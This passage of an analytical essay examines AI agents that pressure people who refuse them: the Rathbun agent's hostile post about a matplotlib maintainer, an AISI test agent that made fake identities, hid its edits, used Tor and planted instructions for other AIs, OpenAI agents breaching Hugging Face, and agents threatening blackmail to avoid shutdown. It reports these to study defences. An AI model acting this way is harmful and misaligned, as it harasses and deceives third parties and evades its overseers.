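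The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without such an order, a 20 per cent chance that the deployer had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. One reason was that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming 8 hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the deployer could have sent it an instruction at any point. The deployer also had an obvious interest in denying involvement, and no outsider has the agent's full logs.

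The deployer published the text file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let people or other AI systems intimidate it and not to be an "asshole". The deployer did not know when "Don't stand down", the instruction that best explains the attack, was added. OpenClaw allows an agent to edit this file, so it is possible that no person chose that instruction.

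Shambaugh asked the deployer to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts but hold the person who registers one responsible for it, which does little for a victim who cannot find that person. The agent stopped when the deployer ended the experiment. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the deployer deleted the machines the agent ran on.

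During the same days, Shambaugh had a complaint against a publisher he could identify, the news site Ars Technica, whose article on the dispute attributed several invented quotations to him. He objected, and the site withdrew the article, admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations and published a statement that drew more than 1,300 comments. The reporter apologized. In another of his posts in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh treated this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site needed their trust. Rathbun, by contrast, did not depend on readers' trust and could replace its name.

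### When dependence leads to pressure

Rathbun could not get its code into matplotlib without a maintainer's approval, so it depended on Shambaugh. In Clark and colleagues' game, a government that depends on a citizen can give way or ignore her, but it cannot punish her for refusing. East Germany's rulers also depended on their people, but they built a wall to stop them from leaving.

Suppose an accepted change is worth 10 to a contributor, and a public attack on the maintainer raises the chance of acceptance by 2 percentage points. The attack is then worth 0.2. A programmer who attacks a maintainer under her own name may lose the trust of other projects, and if that costs her 1 she has no reason to do it. An agent that can write the post for almost nothing and come back under another name might lose only 0.01. In general, pressure pays if

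q × V > K

where q is the increase in the chance of getting approval, V is the value of the approval and K is what the pressure costs the one who applies it. Greater dependence means a higher V, which makes pressure more attractive.

Dependence also makes good conduct more attractive. If testing and explaining the code more carefully would raise the chance of acceptance by 30 percentage points, the contributor would gain 2 after subtracting 1 for the extra effort, about ten times as much as from the attack. A contributor who had to choose between them would do the extra work. Dependence therefore improves conduct when good work can win approval and an attack would lose it.

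The project required a human who understood the code, so Rathbun could not have won approval by doing better work. Rathbun's deployer could have met that condition but wanted the agent to work unsupervised. The maintainers had good reasons for their rule. But an agent that cannot satisfy the person whose approval it needs can only give up the task, apply pressure or find a way around that person, and Rathbun's instructions discouraged giving up.

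The agent may not have weighed any of this. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many furious posts about rejected work, and a file with an instruction not to stand down could easily prompt another one. The inequality is more useful for choosing defences than for explaining what happened inside the agent.

Maintainers can lower q by never reconsidering a decision because of a personal attack. Raising K is harder. Shambaugh called for rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold those owners liable and require platforms to enforce the rules. An owner who expected to be held liable for an attack would have more reason to read an agent's reports. But GitHub would need a reliable way to tell agents from people, and checking everyone's identity would expose contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

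The value of q also depends on the target. Shambaugh recognized that an AI agent had written the post, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had the time and skill to publish his own account. Someone with a secret, or a job application under review, might have accepted the code to get the post taken down. Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI system might find the attack and repeat it as fact.

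### Fake identities in a government test

In July 2026 another open-source maintainer refused an agent's code, and this time the code was malicious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring the agent's skill at cyberattacks. The agent was meant to attack a simulated network, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how it targeted a real project.

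The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files intended to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer did not give in, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

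The refusal protected the software but did not change the agent's goal. Shambaugh's objection produced an apology, whereas this refusal led the agent to hide what it had done. A maintainer can block only one route to the goal, and an agent that keeps searching may get past someone less careful.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These shares are a poor guide to how often such behavior would occur elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the first agent's accounts.

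AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told them to leave strangers alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This partly supports the idea that agents turn to pressure when legitimate work cannot succeed, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

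AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that believes a maintainer is a character in an exercise has less reason to care about deceiving him, but the real maintainer is still deceived. The public account also rests mainly on AISI's own investigation. Scientific American reports that AISI declined to be interviewed, but AISI said it intended to have METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

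AISI linked the episode to recent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. In the largest, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, during another cybersecurity evaluation, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. METR's investigation, published the same month, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

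| | Matplotlib | AISI's test | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | Attack published on 11 February | 25 to 28 July | 11 to 13 July |
| How the deployer learned of it | The agent reported the criticism | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July |
| What the deployer did | Left the agent running for six days | Stopped every run within an hour of the alert | Contained the agents and later paused some training |
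| What the outsider could refuse | Approval of the code | Approval of the code | Nothing, because the agents did not ask |

The maintainers could at least say no. Hugging Face never had a request to decline, because the agents that attacked it needed access to its computers but not anyone's agreement. The company did have a security operation and enough public standing for its disclosure to matter. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its model training, and in September a US senator opened an inquiry into the breach, as Axios reported. The maintainer in AISI's test had no comparable influence and could not have known that the people pressing him were invented for a government experiment. AISI and GitHub later notified the GitHub users the agent had interacted with.

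### What an agent is built to do with an objection

Shambaugh addressed his objection to the agent itself, which raises the question of whether AI companies want their models to take into account objections from someone in his position. OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

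People outside this chain of command have no authority. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives the order in the February 2025 version: OpenAI's rules, developers, users, default guidelines and, last, untrusted text. Untrusted text includes web pages, files and other material that a model reads while it works, so a comment on GitHub counts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, quotes the rule that a model must treat any instructions in such material as information.

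Anthropic draws a similar line in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from its models. Claude should take instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build on Claude and from users. It should treat instructions from anyone else as information but still care about those people's interests. If Claude negotiates on a user's behalf, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them.

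These rules put outsiders at a disadvantage. If Rathbun was running on a model that followed them, the line in its personality file about not standing down counted as an instruction, while Shambaugh's request for better behavior counted only as information. But the rules also protect outsiders. One of the agents in AISI's test hid instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and carry them out, and an assistant that obeyed any text it came across would have followed them. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October lists being misled by third parties among the risks it is meant to control.

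Both companies protect outsiders mainly by limiting what customers can tell a model to do. One aim of OpenAI's Model Spec is to prevent serious harm to "users or others". OpenAI also expects agents that fill in details themselves to control side effects carefully. When a deployer has asked for bug fixes, a false and hostile post about a named volunteer is arguably an unrequested side effect. The rules therefore gave a model reason not to write it, whether or not Shambaugh objected.

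This protection works only if the model detects the harm, and the person harmed often has more information about it than the model. A stranger's request that an agent stop writing to her is good evidence that its messages are unwelcome, and the agent could stop with almost no loss to its user. But an agent that always stopped when someone objected would be useless for chasing an unpaid debt or checking a landlord's repairs, because the debtor or landlord could tell it to go away. I doubt one rule could cover both cases.

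An agent can instead pass the objection to the person it works for, who can judge whether the objection is justified. Rathbun reported the comments it received, but its deployer told it to answer them itself. Robodebt failed in a similar way when senior officials received a summary of the tribunal's ruling but did not follow it up. Developers could make agents pause after an objection until a person has read it, but a deployer who runs the agent on their own computer could remove the pause.

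Neither the Model Spec nor the constitution shows how agents respond in practice, and two disputes with maintainers are too few to tell. To find out, researchers could give many agents the same task and the same request to stop, varying only whether the request came from the user or a stranger. They would need to record whether each agent stopped, tried another route, hid its activity or told its user. In Anthropic's earlier tests, which Shambaugh cites, agents threatened to reveal a man's extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived, and the man worked for the fictional company using the agent, so the tests don't show how agents treat outsiders.

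### Who can change the agent's goals

The deployer can change an agent's goals fastest, so an outsider gains most from reaching the deployer. Rathbun's deployer could have rewritten the agent's personality file in a minute, and AISI stopped all its agents within an hour of the first alert. Shambaugh reached Rathbun's deployer only by making the dispute famous, which few people could do and many victims would not want.

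A vendor can change far more agents at once, by retraining a model, adding filters or cutting off a customer. Shambaugh expected ChatGPT and Claude to refuse to write such an attack if someone asked for it through their own websites. But Rathbun's deployer switched between models from several vendors, so no vendor saw everything the agent did. A vendor that received a complaint would first have had to find out whether its model had written the post. If it had then closed the deployer's account, the agent could have continued with a competitor's model.

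Some models have no vendor that can intervene. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machine. The developer can release a safer version but cannot alter the copies that people already have. If the deployer is also unknown, a victim cannot reach anyone able to change the agent's goals.

Others can still take away what the agent needs. Rathbun's code proposals and its blog were both on GitHub, so it depended on GitHub more than on any maintainer. After AISI's test, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms, and it helped remove what they had left behind. GitHub could do this without knowing how the models worked or what they were trying to achieve. But AISI had told GitHub which activity to look for, and a victim of an anonymous agent would have to find that activity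 without such help. The agent in AISI's test had also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Closing an account makes it harder for an agent to pressure people, but the agent can open another account and approach the next maintainer.
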